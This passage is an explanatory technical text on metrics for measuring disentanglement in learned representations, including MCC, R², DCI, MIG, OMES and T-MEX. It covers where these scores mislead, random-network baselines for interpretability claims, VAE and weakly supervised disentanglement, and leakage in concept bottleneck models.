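where κ is capacity, ℓ_base is the error of a trivial guess and ℓ_best is the lowest error possible. E is 1 if the simplest probe already does as well as any. It is 0 if the error falls in a straight line from ℓ_base to ℓ_best.

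Eastwood and colleagues separate two properties that R² combines, explicitness and informativeness. A noisy copy of the factors has high explicitness but imperfect informativeness, because a simple probe recovers all the available information but no probe can remove the noise. An evenly mixed code has perfect informativeness and, for a linear probe, perfect explicitness, but its disentanglement is 0. With random forests, the explicitness of a mixed code built from the MPI3D factors fell to 0.72, because a tree splits on one unit at a time and needs many splits to undo even a linear mixture.

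### Holding or varying one factor

The beta-VAE and FactorVAE scores are named after two types of network designed to produce disentangled codes. For both scores, the researcher intervenes on the data rather than the network, by choosing which images to compare.

For the beta-VAE score, the researcher picks a factor at random and draws a batch of image pairs in which both images share that factor's value. The researcher then takes the absolute difference between the two codes in each pair and averages these differences over the batch. Units that encode the shared factor should differ least. After repeating this for many batches, the researcher trains a linear classifier to predict the shared factor from each batch's average. The classifier's accuracy is the score, and guessing among K factors would give 1/K.

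The FactorVAE score uses batches in which every image has the same value of one factor. The researcher divides each unit's output by its standard deviation over the whole dataset and finds the unit that varies least within each batch. The researcher then matches each unit to the factor that was most often held fixed when that unit varied least. The score is the fraction of batches for which this matching gives the correct factor.

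The mixed code gets a perfect score on both measures if the batches are large enough. Fixing shape leaves u₁ with 20% of its variance and u₂ with 80%, and fixing colour does the opposite, so a classifier can tell which factor was fixed. Dapueto and colleagues class both as measures of modularity, but a unit can get a perfect score just by responding to one factor more than to the others.

Dapueto and colleagues designed OMES (overlap multiple encoding scores) to avoid the classifier. It works with minimal pairs.

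1. Discard units whose standard deviation is below 0.05, since they are inactive. Let L be the number that remain.
2. For each factor j, take the pairs that differ only in j. For each unit i, compute the correlation between its values on the first and second images of the pairs, and set Sᵢⱼ = 1 − |correlation|. A unit that ignores the factor has Sᵢⱼ = 0.
3. Compare each unit's row of S with an ideal row, which has 1 for factor j and 0 elsewhere. The overlap score is OSᵢⱼ = 1 − (1/K) [(1 − Sᵢⱼ) + Σ_{k≠j} Sᵢₖ]. It measures modularity.
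4. Compare each factor's column with an ideal column in the same way. The multiple encoding score is MESᵢⱼ = 1 − (1/L) [(1 − Sᵢⱼ) + Σ_{h≠i} Sₕⱼ]. It measures compactness.
5. For each factor, take either the maximum or the average of each score over the units, giving OSⱼ and MESⱼ.
6. Combine them: OMES = (1/K) Σⱼ [α OSⱼ + (1 − α) MESⱼ]. The researcher chooses α, between 0 and 1, to set the balance between modularity and compactness.

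In pairs that differ only in shape, the two values of u₁ share the term 0.5c but have unrelated values of s, so their covariance is 0.25 and their correlation is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. S is therefore 0.8 for u₁ and shape. The other entries are calculated the same way.

| S | Shape | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| u₂ | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Using the maximum in step 5 gives the mixed code a score of 0.8 for any α and the clean code a score of 1. Using the average gives both 0.5, so only the maximum distinguishes them here. Another advantage of OMES is that S directly shows which units respond to which factors.

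### Measuring mutual information

Correlation captures only straight-line relationships. Mutual information captures any kind, but it is harder to estimate. The usual method is to sort the values of the factor and the unit into bins, count how often each combination occurs, and compute

I(v; u) = Σ P(a, b) log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))],

where a runs over the factor's bins and b over the unit's.

The mutual information gap (MIG) works like SAP. For each factor, it is the information in the best unit minus the information in the second best, divided by the factor's entropy H:

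MIGⱼ = [I(vⱼ; u_best) − I(vⱼ; u_second)] / H(vⱼ)

The overall score is the average over factors, and it measures compactness. The Modularity score of Ridgeway and Mozer starts from the unit instead. It compares the factor that the unit reveals most about with all the others:

Modularityᵢ = 1 − Σ_{j≠best} I(uᵢ; vⱼ)² / [(K − 1) I(uᵢ; v_best)²]

The overall score is the average over units.

MIG and Modularity can be at opposite extremes for the same code. If the only active unit stores shape and colour together as a two-digit number, MIG is 1, because no other unit carries information about either factor, but Modularity is 0. Storing each angle as a sine and a cosine reverses the scores. *Measuring Disentanglement* reports a Modularity of 1.0 and a MIG of 0.0 for such a code with four angles.

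If s and c are normally distributed, the mixed code can be scored by hand, because a correlation of r corresponds to −½ log₂(1 − r²) bits of information. Each unit carries 1.16 bits about one factor and 0.16 about the other. Modularity is 1 − (0.16/1.16)² = 0.98, because squaring the small ratio brings it close to zero. Sorting each factor into ten equally common bins gives an entropy of 3.3 bits and a MIG just under 0.3.

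These two scores also depend on the distribution of the factors. If s and c can only be +1 or −1, u₁ can only be 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 or −1.5, and each value corresponds to exactly one combination of s and c. With a separate bin for each value, Modularity and MIG both drop to 0, while MCC, R² and DCI (with a linear probe) stay the same.

InfoMEC (2023) scores modularity, explicitness and compactness separately, using information-based measures. According to Dapueto and colleagues, it applies only to quantised codes, in which each unit takes one of a limited set of values.

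### Why the scores disagree

| Score | What it measures | Clean code | Mixed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | modularity and compactness together | 1 | 0.89 |
| R² | explicitness | 1 | 1 |
| SAP | compactness | 1 | 0.60 |
| DCI disentanglement | modularity | 1 | 0.08 |
| DCI completeness | compactness | 1 | 0.08 |
| beta-VAE and FactorVAE scores | modularity | 1 | 1 |
| OMES (maximum) | modularity and compactness | 1 | 0.80 |
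| MIG (normal factors) | compactness | 1 | just under 0.3 |
| Modularity (normal factors) | modularity | 1 | 0.98 |

All the scores rate the clean code as separated, but their values for the mixed code range from 0.08 to 1. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) attributes such disagreements to the scores being designed to reflect different characteristics. This mostly explains the disagreement among R², MCC and DCI disentanglement, the three scores that matter most for current work.

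R² depends on the whole code, so reversible linear mixing cannot lower it. It is the right score for testing whether a linear probe can read shape and colour, as a monitoring tool might need to. MCC depends on how well a single unit matches a factor. Used alone to estimate shape, u₁ would capture about 80% (0.89²) of the variance in shape, which may be enough for a rough reading.

DCI disentanglement depends on how the probe has to combine the units. To read shape exactly, the probe must use u₂ to subtract the colour in u₁, so u₂ matters for shape as well. Raising u₁ alone changes shape twice as much as colour, matching the two-to-one ratio in the table of importances. Of the three scores, DCI disentanglement is therefore the closest guide to the side effects of changing a single unit, provided the network reads the factors the same way the probe does.

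The numbers are also on different scales. If each unit holds its own factor plus ε times the other, the scores are as follows.

| ε | R² | MCC | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.56 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.002 |

A little mixing barely lowers MCC but cuts DCI disentanglement nearly in half. MCC never falls below 0.71 for this kind of code, so 0.74 is close to the worst possible result. An MCC is hard to interpret without knowing how a thoroughly mixed code would score.

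All of these scores except R² depend on the choice of unit axes. Rotating the clean code by 45 degrees gives an MCC of 0.71 and a DCI disentanglement of 0, both worse than for the mixed code, even though the directions for shape and colour are still at right angles. *Enriching Disentanglement* (2023) also reports that scores disagree on a rotated code. The code had an informativeness of 1.00 and a beta-VAE score of 0.96, but a DCI disentanglement of 0.40, a MIG of 0.17 and a FactorVAE score of 0.34, about the same as for a random code.

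The differences between scores can be useful when a researcher reports several together. Eastwood and colleagues connect DCI-ES to identifiability, a guarantee that learning recovers the true factors except for stated changes, such as reordering and rescaling. They assume that the simplest probe is linear. If informativeness and explicitness are both 1, the code is a reversible linear mixture of the factors, like the mixed code. The next two results also require as many units as factors, and a measure of importance that is zero only when the probe ignores a unit. If disentanglement, completeness and informativeness are all 1, each unit is a reversible, possibly nonlinear, function of one factor. If explicitness is also 1, the units are the standardised factors, except perhaps for their order and signs.

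### Which scores researchers use now

Most of these scores date from 2016 to 2018, and several are still standard. Joshi and colleagues searched major machine learning venues for papers from 2020 to 2025 on causal representation learning and nonlinear independent component analysis, two approaches to recovering hidden factors. Of the 62 papers they found, 25 used MCC, 9 used R² and 2 used DCI. None used MIG, and several used no standard score.

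Neighbouring fields score separation differently. In disentangled representation learning, Dapueto and colleagues (2024) described DCI and MIG as the most widely used scores. In *GDLAM*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) report Modularity, MIG and DCI for a network that learns to represent actions from video. They score blocks of units instead of single units, with recorded actions as the ground truth. For language models, Mueller and colleagues (2025) used MCC and the four DCI-ES scores other than size.

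## When the scores mislead

When a trained network gets a low score, the network may be poorly trained or the metric may be flawed, and it is hard to tell which. Joshi and colleagues avoided this problem by producing codes with formulas instead of trained networks. Some formulas kept the factors separate, and others mixed them. They applied these formulas to randomly drawn factor values and scored the results. Since they knew exactly how each code related to the factors, any wrong verdict had to come from the metric.

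They set four requirements for a good score:

1. If the formula for the code stays the same, the score should not change with the correlation between factors.
2. Leaving a factor out should lower the score only if the remaining factors do not determine it.
3. Adding units should not change the score if the code recovers the same factors equally well.
4. Pure noise should score about 0.

None of the scores they examined meets all four, and MCC, the most common one, meets none.

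### Correlated factors

In the mixed code, u₁ = s + 0.5c and u₂ = 0.5s + c. Suppose shape and colour now have a correlation of r instead of 0. The variance of u₁ becomes 1 + 0.25 + r, and its covariance with shape becomes 1 + 0.5r. The same holds for u₂ and colour, so

MCC = (1 + 0.5r) / √(1.25 + r).

| Correlation r | MCC, clean code | MCC, mixed code | DCI disentanglement, mixed code |
|---|---|---|---|
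| 0 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.08 |

The code has not changed, and raising u₁ by 1 still raises shape by 4/3 and lowers colour by 2/3. MCC rises only because shape and colour are now so strongly correlated that a blend of the two resembles either one. A strong negative correlation has the same effect. MCC falls to 0.87 at r = −0.5, then rises again towards 1 as r approaches −1. Joshi and colleagues found that the bias gets worse as the number of factors grows.

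DCI disentanglement stays at 0.08 here because a linear probe reads the factors by solving the two equations, which do not involve r. With ten factors, however, it fell to nearly zero even for moderate mixing, so it could hardly distinguish moderately mixed codes from thoroughly mixed ones. R² is stable but cannot distinguish the two codes, because it stays at 1 for both. MIG, by contrast, scores clean codes too low when the factors are correlated. For clean codes with at least five factors, it dropped from about 0.8 to about 0.2 as the correlation rose from 0 to 0.99, because each unit also carried information about the other factors.

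Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, proposed T-MEX (test-based measurement exclusivity), a score for factors that influence one another. A researcher first writes down which unit should encode which factor. For every unit and factor, a statistical test checks whether the two are independent given all the other factors. If the factors are colour and shape, for example, one test checks whether a unit still carries information about colour once shape is known. T-MEX is the number of results that contradict the expected pattern, so lower is better.

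For the clean code, u₁ should depend on shape but not on colour, and u₂ the reverse. u₁ doesn't vary when shape is fixed, so the clean code scores 0 apart from testing errors. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and never misses a real link, the expected score is 2 × 0.05 = 0.1. In the mixed code, u₁ still varies with colour when shape is fixed, and u₂ with shape when colour is fixed. With enough data, the mixed code scores 2, whether r is 0 or 0.9.

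Yao and colleagues tested this on three causally related hidden variables. They wanted a code that captured only the first variable, and they compared three codes: one from a well-trained network, one from a badly trained network, and one made by mixing the other two variables into the well-trained network's code.

| Code | T-MEX | R² for the intended variable | R² for the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
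| Well trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.75 and 0.80 |
| Badly trained | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 and 0.87 |
| Deliberately mixed | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 and 0.66 |

The deliberately mixed code looks reasonably good by R², because it predicts the intended variable well and the other two less well than the good code does. T-MEX, however, detected both unwanted links in all 50 simulated datasets. It also tracked the errors in causal effects estimated from each code. The researchers found a similar pattern in videos of ants. Among networks that recognised grooming with over 80% accuracy, those with a T-MEX of 0 gave better estimates of how a treatment affected grooming than those with a T-MEX of 1.

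T-MEX only counts links, so a little information about colour in the shape unit affects the score as much as a lot. The tests also need more data as the correlation between factors rises. If shape and colour are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, fixing shape leaves only 19% of the variance in colour to test with.

### Missing and redundant factors

MCC can be perfect even when a code leaves out most of the factors. Joshi and colleagues started with a code for ten independent factors and kept fewer and fewer of them. R² fell in proportion, to about 0.5 with five factors left, but MCC stayed at 1 even with only one left, because they averaged it over the matched pairs alone. Dividing by the total number of factors, as in the formula given earlier, would give 0.1 for the one-factor code. Anyone comparing published MCC values for codes with fewer units than factors therefore needs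 to know which version the researchers used.

In the paper's main experiment, DCI disentanglement declines steadily as factors go missing, but according to a proof in the appendix, it tends to 1 however many are missing. The difference probably lies in how the calculation treats a factor that the probe cannot predict. For example, a code might have a single unit, which holds shape, and no unit for colour. If the probe gives that unit exactly zero importance for colour, colour drops out of the calculation and the score is 1. But a probe fitted to a finite sample may pick up a tiny chance correlation between the unit and colour. Scaling the importances for each factor to add up to 1 turns that tiny value into full importance, and the score is 0. Either way, DCI disentanglement should be reported with informativeness, which does fall when a factor is missing.

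A code can leave out a factor without losing information. For example, a resistor's resistance R depends on its temperature T, roughly as R = R₀(1 + αT), where R₀ and α are constants. The voltage across it is V = IR, where I is the current. A dataset might list all four quantities as factors, but temperature and current determine the other two, so a code that stores only T and I is complete.

R² and DCI disentanglement can detect that resistance is redundant, because a probe can predict it from temperature alone. In tests with formulas of the same kind, Joshi and colleagues found that no score detected the redundancy of a factor that, like voltage, depends on two others together. For R², this is a limitation of the probe, because temperature and current determine voltage exactly and a powerful enough probe would reach an R² of 1. A linear probe can also do well if one factor varies little.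 With an alternating current that averages zero and a resistance whose standard deviation is 10% of its mean, current alone explains 99% of the variance in voltage. If the standard deviation of the resistance equals its mean, current explains only half.

Redundancy can also lower the score when each concept has its own unit. Suppose temperature, resistance, current and voltage are represented this way. A linear probe can read both temperature and resistance from either the temperature unit or the resistance unit. If it divides the importance equally for both concepts, those two units each get a disentanglement score of 0.5 and the overall score is 0.75, even though no unit mixes concepts.

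### More units than factors

The DCI disentanglement score can mislead when a network has far more units than the dataset has factors, as many networks do. Joshi and colleagues built codes in which every unit was a different linear mixture of all the factors. The score rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 units per factor to about 0.80 with ten, even though every unit was still a mixture.

A likely reason is that extra units give the probe more ways to read the same factor. Add two units to the mixed code:

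u₃ = s − 0.5c and u₄ = −0.5s + c.

Now s = (u₁ + u₃)/2 and c = (u₂ + u₄)/2. A lasso probe selects these formulas over the earlier ones because their weights are smaller in total. It uses u₁ and u₃ only for shape, and u₂ and u₄ only for colour, so DCI disentanglement jumps from 0.08 to 1, even though all four units mix the two factors. A ridge regression, which spreads its weights over many units, also recovers both factors exactly but gives a score of 0.08. The score depends on the probe, and the code alone does not determine which probe is right.

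MCC can also be too low when several units encode the same factor. Joshi and colleagues gave each factor its own group of units, such as the sine and cosine of an angle, or a set of units that each respond to one part of the range. No unit mixed factors, and each group determined its factor completely. But MCC fell from about 0.85 with two units per factor to about 0.65 with ten, because it counts only one unit for each factor. Among the codes with extra units, only those made of scaled copies of single factors kept every score stable.

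### Pure noise

With few examples and many units, some unit will correlate with any factor by chance. If there are n examples, a chance correlation is typically about 1/√n. The largest of m such correlations is roughly

√(2 ln m / n).

In a language-model layer with 4,096 units, the unit that best matches a concept would have a correlation of about 0.24 by chance when tested on 300 examples. An MCC of 0.3 would be only slightly better than noise.

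Joshi and colleagues report an MCC of 0.83 for pure noise with half as many units as examples. The formula gives 0.48 for that case, which corresponds to 10 units and only 20 examples. Even so small a sample doesn't explain the 0.83, because MCC cannot exceed the average of each factor's best correlation, which should be a little over 0.4 for 10 units of noise and 20 examples. The 0.83 figure should not be applied to language models, where researchers use more examples.

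Their rule of thumb, that MCC is unreliable when there is more than one unit for every ten examples, is also imperfect because the score for noise doesn't depend only on that ratio. By the formula, noise would score about 0.21 with 10 units and 100 examples, but only 0.04 with 1,000 units and 10,000 examples. It is safer to score random numbers with the same dimensions as the real code and use the result as a baseline. R² stayed near 0 for noise in their tests because they measured it on examples that the probe had not seen.

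### Untrained networks

An untrained network is a more demanding baseline than noise, because its random layers pass on much of the information in the input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for the number of tests. The paper reviews similar false findings from neural networks with random weights and proposes a simple check. Researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to B copies with random weights. If b of the copies score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

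(b + 1) / (B + 1).

Twenty copies are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05.

The paper applies this check to BERT, an early language model, with 100 random copies. Linear probes distinguished positive from negative film reviews far better than guessing at every layer, but no layer did significantly better than the random copies. When the probes identified parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies. The other layers still contain that information, but much of it comes from the embeddings (the numbers that stand for each word at the input) and remains after random processing.

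A third test probed a small model, Pythia-160m, for the coordinates of named places. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and passing them through random layers reduced it to about 0.38. The trained model's final layers scored significantly higher than that. So the model had learned something about geography, but its R² should be compared with 0.38 rather than 0.

The same problem affects sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a layer's code as a longer list of features, few of them active at once. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied them to trained and randomised models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. In one common test, a language model describes what activates a feature, then uses that description to recognise text that activates it. In many settings, features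 from randomised models scored about as well as those from trained models. The randomised models' features tended to respond to only one or a few tokens (words or parts of words), which makes them easy to describe. In the trained models, features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, but the test did not capture this difference.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder and kept training from changing them much, if at all. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normally trained autoencoders, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. In a separate test on synthetic codes with 3,200 known features that occurred at different frequencies, three of four common autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of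 the features.

*SAEBench* (2025) reports that autoencoders applied to a trained model clearly outperformed those applied to a random one on most measures that use labelled concepts. A probe applied directly to the layer's activations reached 94% accuracy in the trained model and 84% in the random one. Labelled concepts are therefore worth using, though most of the probe's accuracy does not depend on the model's training.

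### Choosing scores and baselines

Joshi and colleagues summarise how far each score meets their requirements.

| Score | Unaffected by correlation | Handles missing and redundant factors | Unaffected by extra units | Near 0 for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | no | no | no | no |
| R² | yes | partly | no | yes |
| DCI disentanglement | partly | partly | no | partly |
| MIG | no | no | no | partly |
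| T-MEX | partly | no | no | partly |

Joshi and colleagues consider MCC, R² and DCI disentanglement all reliable when the factors are independent, there are as many units as factors, and there are enough examples. For correlated factors, they recommend R². R² is a good way to check whether a code contains the factors, but it cannot show whether the factors are separate. T-MEX or DCI with a linear probe is better for that, provided there are no more units than factors. When there are extra units, Joshi and colleagues recommend reporting several scores and comparing the code with codes that have exactly as many units as factors.

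It also helps to test each claim separately. In *Towards Identifiable Representations Under Misspecified Structure*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) prove two guarantees, that their method recovers the factors as a group and that it recovers each factor individually, and evaluate them separately. The second guarantee assumes that the factors are independent, so the usual objection to MCC does not apply there.

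The right baseline also depends on the claim. A network with random weights can show whether training mattered, and shuffled labels can show whether a probe is fitting noise. For modularity, the most useful baseline suggested in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is a random rotation of the code, which keeps all the information but changes how it lines up with the units. With independent factors, about half of all rotations of the mixed code have an MCC at least as high as the original 0.89, so that score is no evidence that u₁ and u₂ are special. For the clean code, only rotations that leave each factor in its own unit match the score of 1.

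Even when a comparison with random networks rules out chance, it can't show which of two equally well-fitting explanations is correct. Suppose two units both copy an on/off input, and the output is on if either unit is on. Switching off either unit alone doesn't change the output, so a researcher could conclude that the network relies only on the first unit, or only on the second. In this small case, turning on each unit separately while the input is off shows that both affect the output. In a large network, researchers may not know which combinations of units to test.

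It is also unclear how often trained networks produce codes like the ones Joshi and colleagues built, and they call for a systematic study of how the scores fail on learned codes. Their classification does not cover factors with discrete values or networks that can give the same input a different code each time.

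## What networks learn when trained on known factors

What a network learns depends partly on how much its training data reveal about the factors. Researchers can train it on images alone, on pairs of images that share some factors, or on images with every factor labelled. A synthetic dataset allows all three because researchers can withhold the labels during training and use them afterwards to score the network's representation.

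### Training on images alone

Most methods that use no labels build on the variational autoencoder (VAE), in which an encoder network compresses an image x into a code z and a decoder network rebuilds the image from z. For each unit of z, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a variance σ², and the decoder receives a value drawn at random from the normal distribution with that mean and variance.

Higgins and colleagues introduced the beta-VAE in 2017. Its training maximises the average over all images of

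E[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is higher when the decoder rebuilds the image more accurately. In the second, q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution for the image, and p(z) is a fixed distribution in which all units are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. For a single unit, it is

½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1).

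A unit that encodes nothing about the image has μ = 0 and σ = 1, and its penalty is 0. A unit with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1 has a penalty of 2.3. An ordinary VAE has β = 1, and a higher β increases the penalty for carrying information in the code.

Averaged over all images, the KL term has two parts: the mutual information between image and code, and the distance between the overall distribution of codes and p(z). Shrinking the second part makes the units more independent, so this part penalizes the mixed code from earlier sections, whose two units have a correlation of 0.8. FactorVAE, a later method, keeps β at 1 and adds a separate penalty for dependence among the units.

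### Why independent units are not enough

A network can learn independent units that don't match the true factors. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that no method is guaranteed to recover those factors from unlabelled images without assumptions about both the network and the data.

Suppose shape s and colour c are independent and normally distributed, with variance 1. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives

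a = (s + c)/√2 and b = (c − s)/√2.

Both new variables also have variance 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and because they are jointly normal, they are therefore independent. A scatter plot of s against c is a round cloud, which looks the same after rotation.

One program could choose s and c at random and make a picture from them. Another could choose a and b at random, compute s = (a − b)/√2 and c = (a + b)/√2, and then make the picture in the same way. The two programs produce the same pictures equally often, so no one can tell from the pictures which program made them. Yet a network with the code (s, c) has separated the first program's factors and thoroughly mixed the second's, while a network with the code (a, b) has done the opposite.

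The theorem extends this to any set of independent, continuous factors. The proof converts each factor to its percentile, and each percentile to the matching value of a normal variable. It then rotates these normal variables so that each new one depends on all the old ones, and converts the results back to the original scales. The new variables have the same distribution as the true factors, but changing any true factor changes all of them. Infinitely many rotations do this. Hyvärinen and Pajunen obtained a similar result in 1999 for independent component analysis, an older method for separating mixed signals.

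*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the theorem holds even with infinitely many images, so more data would not help. But it notes that real data have structure, and that some networks may naturally settle on the true factors instead of a rotation of them. Experiments are needed to test whether they do.

### How much the random seed matters

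Locatello and colleagues tested six methods, including the beta-VAE and FactorVAE, on seven datasets: dSprites, three variants of it, Shapes3D, and two sets of pictures, one of cars and one of toys. They ran each method on each dataset at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds per strength. The seed determines random details of training, such as the initial weights. This produced 12,600 networks (6 × 6 × 50 × 7), all with the same architecture and ten units in the code.

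On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the separation scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the other 41% came from the random seed. Because of the seed, a run with a poor setting often scored higher than a run with a good one.

Locatello and colleagues tried to recognise lucky runs without labels, using quantities such as the reconstruction error, but none reliably tracked the separation scores. Good settings did not carry over well to other datasets and scores either. When they chose the setting that had scored best with one seed, it did at least as well as a randomly chosen network 81% of the time on the same dataset and score. This fell to 59% on a different dataset, and to 55% when both the dataset and the score were different.

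The penalties made the random draws that the decoder receives less correlated, as intended. But researchers normally use the means as the code, and for most methods the means became more correlated as the penalty grew. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, by Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), expanded the study to more than 14,000 networks and eight datasets and reached the same conclusions. Much of the field then turned to methods that use some supervision.

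### Pairs that share some factors

Two video frames taken a moment apart usually differ in only a few factors. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, imitated this by generating pairs of images that share some factors and differ in the rest. Their main method, Ada-GVAE, trains on these pairs without labels for which factors changed or how many.

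1. Encode both images, which gives two normal distributions for each unit.
2. For each unit i, compute the KL divergence δᵢ between its two distributions.
3. Set a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest divergence: τ = ½(max δᵢ + min δᵢ).
4. Treat every unit with δᵢ < τ as shared. Average its two means and its two variances, and use the result for both images.
5. Decode both images, and add up the beta-VAE objective for the two.

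Suppose a code has four units, all with σ = 0.5, and the means for the two images differ by 0.1, 2, 0.2 and 0.1. When the variances are equal, δ is the squared difference divided by 2σ², which gives 0.02, 8, 0.08 and 0.02. The threshold is 4.01, so the method averages every unit except the second. Those three units now give the decoder the same information about both images, so only the second unit can convey how the images differ.

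The impossibility theorem does not rule out learning from pairs, because rotating the code changes which units differ between the two objects. If two objects have the same shape but their colours differ by 2, only the colour unit of the clean code changes. In the rotated code, a and b both change, by 1.41 each. A method that relies on one factor changing and the other staying the same has to average one of these two units across the pair, so the decoder loses part of the colour difference. With the clean code, the method can average the shape unit without losing information, because its value is the same for both objects.

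Locatello and colleagues proved that, with unlimited pairs, any model that fits the data must recover every factor, except for the factors' order and scale. The proof assumes independent, continuous factors, a smooth and reversible process for making images, and a known number of changes per pair. It also requires that, for every factor, two pairs can have that factor as the only one unchanged in both. With seven factors, as in MPI3D, this condition can be met only if at least three factors change in each pair. In the experiments, however, Ada-GVAE worked better when fewer factors changed, so the condition is probably stricter than the method needs.

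The threshold, which replaces the known number of changes, has no such guarantee. If one factor changes a lot and another only a little, the smaller change can fall below the threshold and disappear in the averaging. An evenly rotated code can also go undetected. When units a and b change by the same amount and the other units don't change, both exceed the threshold, so the method averages neither and the decoder loses no information.

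Ada-GVAE still worked well in practice. On five datasets, it consistently had higher DCI disentanglement than 9,000 networks trained without pairs, and it remained competitive when the researchers used labels to pick the best of those 9,000. They picked the Ada-GVAE networks by reconstruction error alone, so training on pairs also made it much easier to recognise a good run. Setting β = 1 usually worked best, which suggests that the pairs produced most of the disentanglement that researchers had expected from the penalty.

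### Concept bottleneck models

Full labels remove the ambiguity because they specify which factors to find. A concept bottleneck model has one unit for each labelled concept. Its concept encoder predicts the concepts from the input, and its head predicts the task label from those concepts alone. For example, a model that detects melanoma might use dots and streaks on the skin as its concepts. A doctor who sees that the model has wrongly detected streaks can correct that concept, and the head then updates the diagnosis.

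In 2020 Koh and colleagues described three ways to train such a model. In independent training, the head learns from the true concept values. In sequential training, the encoder learns first, and the head then learns from the encoder's predictions. In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising

λ × (concept error) + (task error),

where λ sets the weight of the concept labels.

The labels ensure that the unit named for a concept predicts that concept, but the unit can still carry other information, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the unit for "red" outputs 0.99 for red round objects and 0.90 for red elongated ones. Both values round to 1, so the unit labels both kinds of object correctly, but the head can use the difference to infer the shape.

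In an early demonstration, *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) trained a model to classify handwritten digits as odd or even using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The training and test images included no 4s or 5s, so both concepts were false for every image. The model's accuracy should have been no better than 50%, but it was 69%.

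The encoder was trained first, so it could not have learned to help with the task. The extra information came from the concept probabilities, which depend on how close an image is to the encoder's boundary between "4" and "not 4". For example, a handwritten 9 might be closer to that boundary than a 0. The probabilities therefore reflect a digit's general appearance, which helps predict whether it is odd.

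A missing concept makes leakage worse. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data with three independent on/off concepts and trained models to predict whether at least two were on, but provided labels for only two of the concepts. If exactly one of the labeled concepts is on, the answer depends on the third, so predictions from the true values of the two labeled concepts can reach an area under the ROC curve of at most 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999. Each of its two concept units predicted the missing concept with a score of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance.

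Adding a third, unlabelled unit for the missing concept did not solve the problem, because it did not reliably learn that concept and sometimes learned the other two. In a separate test on digits, forcing the concept representations to be uncorrelated also failed. Two representations can be uncorrelated and still carry information about each other.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage as the information in a predicted concept beyond what the true concept would carry. Their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) for concept i is

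CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)),

where cᵢ is the true concept, ĉᵢ the predicted one, y the task label, I mutual information and H entropy. The interconcept leakage score (ICL) does the same for two concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

Each score is then averaged over the concepts or pairs of concepts.

Suppose the task is "red or elongated", and each concept is on half the time, independently of the other. The label is then true three quarters of the time and has an entropy of 0.81 bits. The true value of "red" provides 0.31 of those bits, or 38%. A unit that encodes "red" and nothing else has a CTL of 0. If a unit's exact value determines the task label, its CTL is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62, even if it also predicts "red" perfectly.

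Subtracting the true information avoids the problem described earlier, where correlated factors make a clean code look mixed. However, CTL measures one unit at a time, so it misses any information about the task that is present only in a combination of units.

To check the scores, Parisini and colleagues gave each model's head the true concept values and measured how much accuracy it lost compared with a head trained on those values. A head that depends on leaked information should do worse when given the true concepts. Ordinary accuracy can miss this dependence. Two models trained on a version of Shapes3D both had perfect concept and task accuracy, but when given the true concepts, the one with λ = 0.1 lost no accuracy, while the one with λ = 0.01 lost 67 percentage points.

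Across six settings with synthetic data and two with real images, the correlation with this loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for CTL and from 0.41 to 0.86 for ICL. The older Oracle Impurity Score, which trains extra networks to predict each concept from the units of the others, had a lower correlation than CTL in all eight settings. It also gave substantial scores to models that pass only 0s and 1s to the head, even though these models do not leak in this sense.

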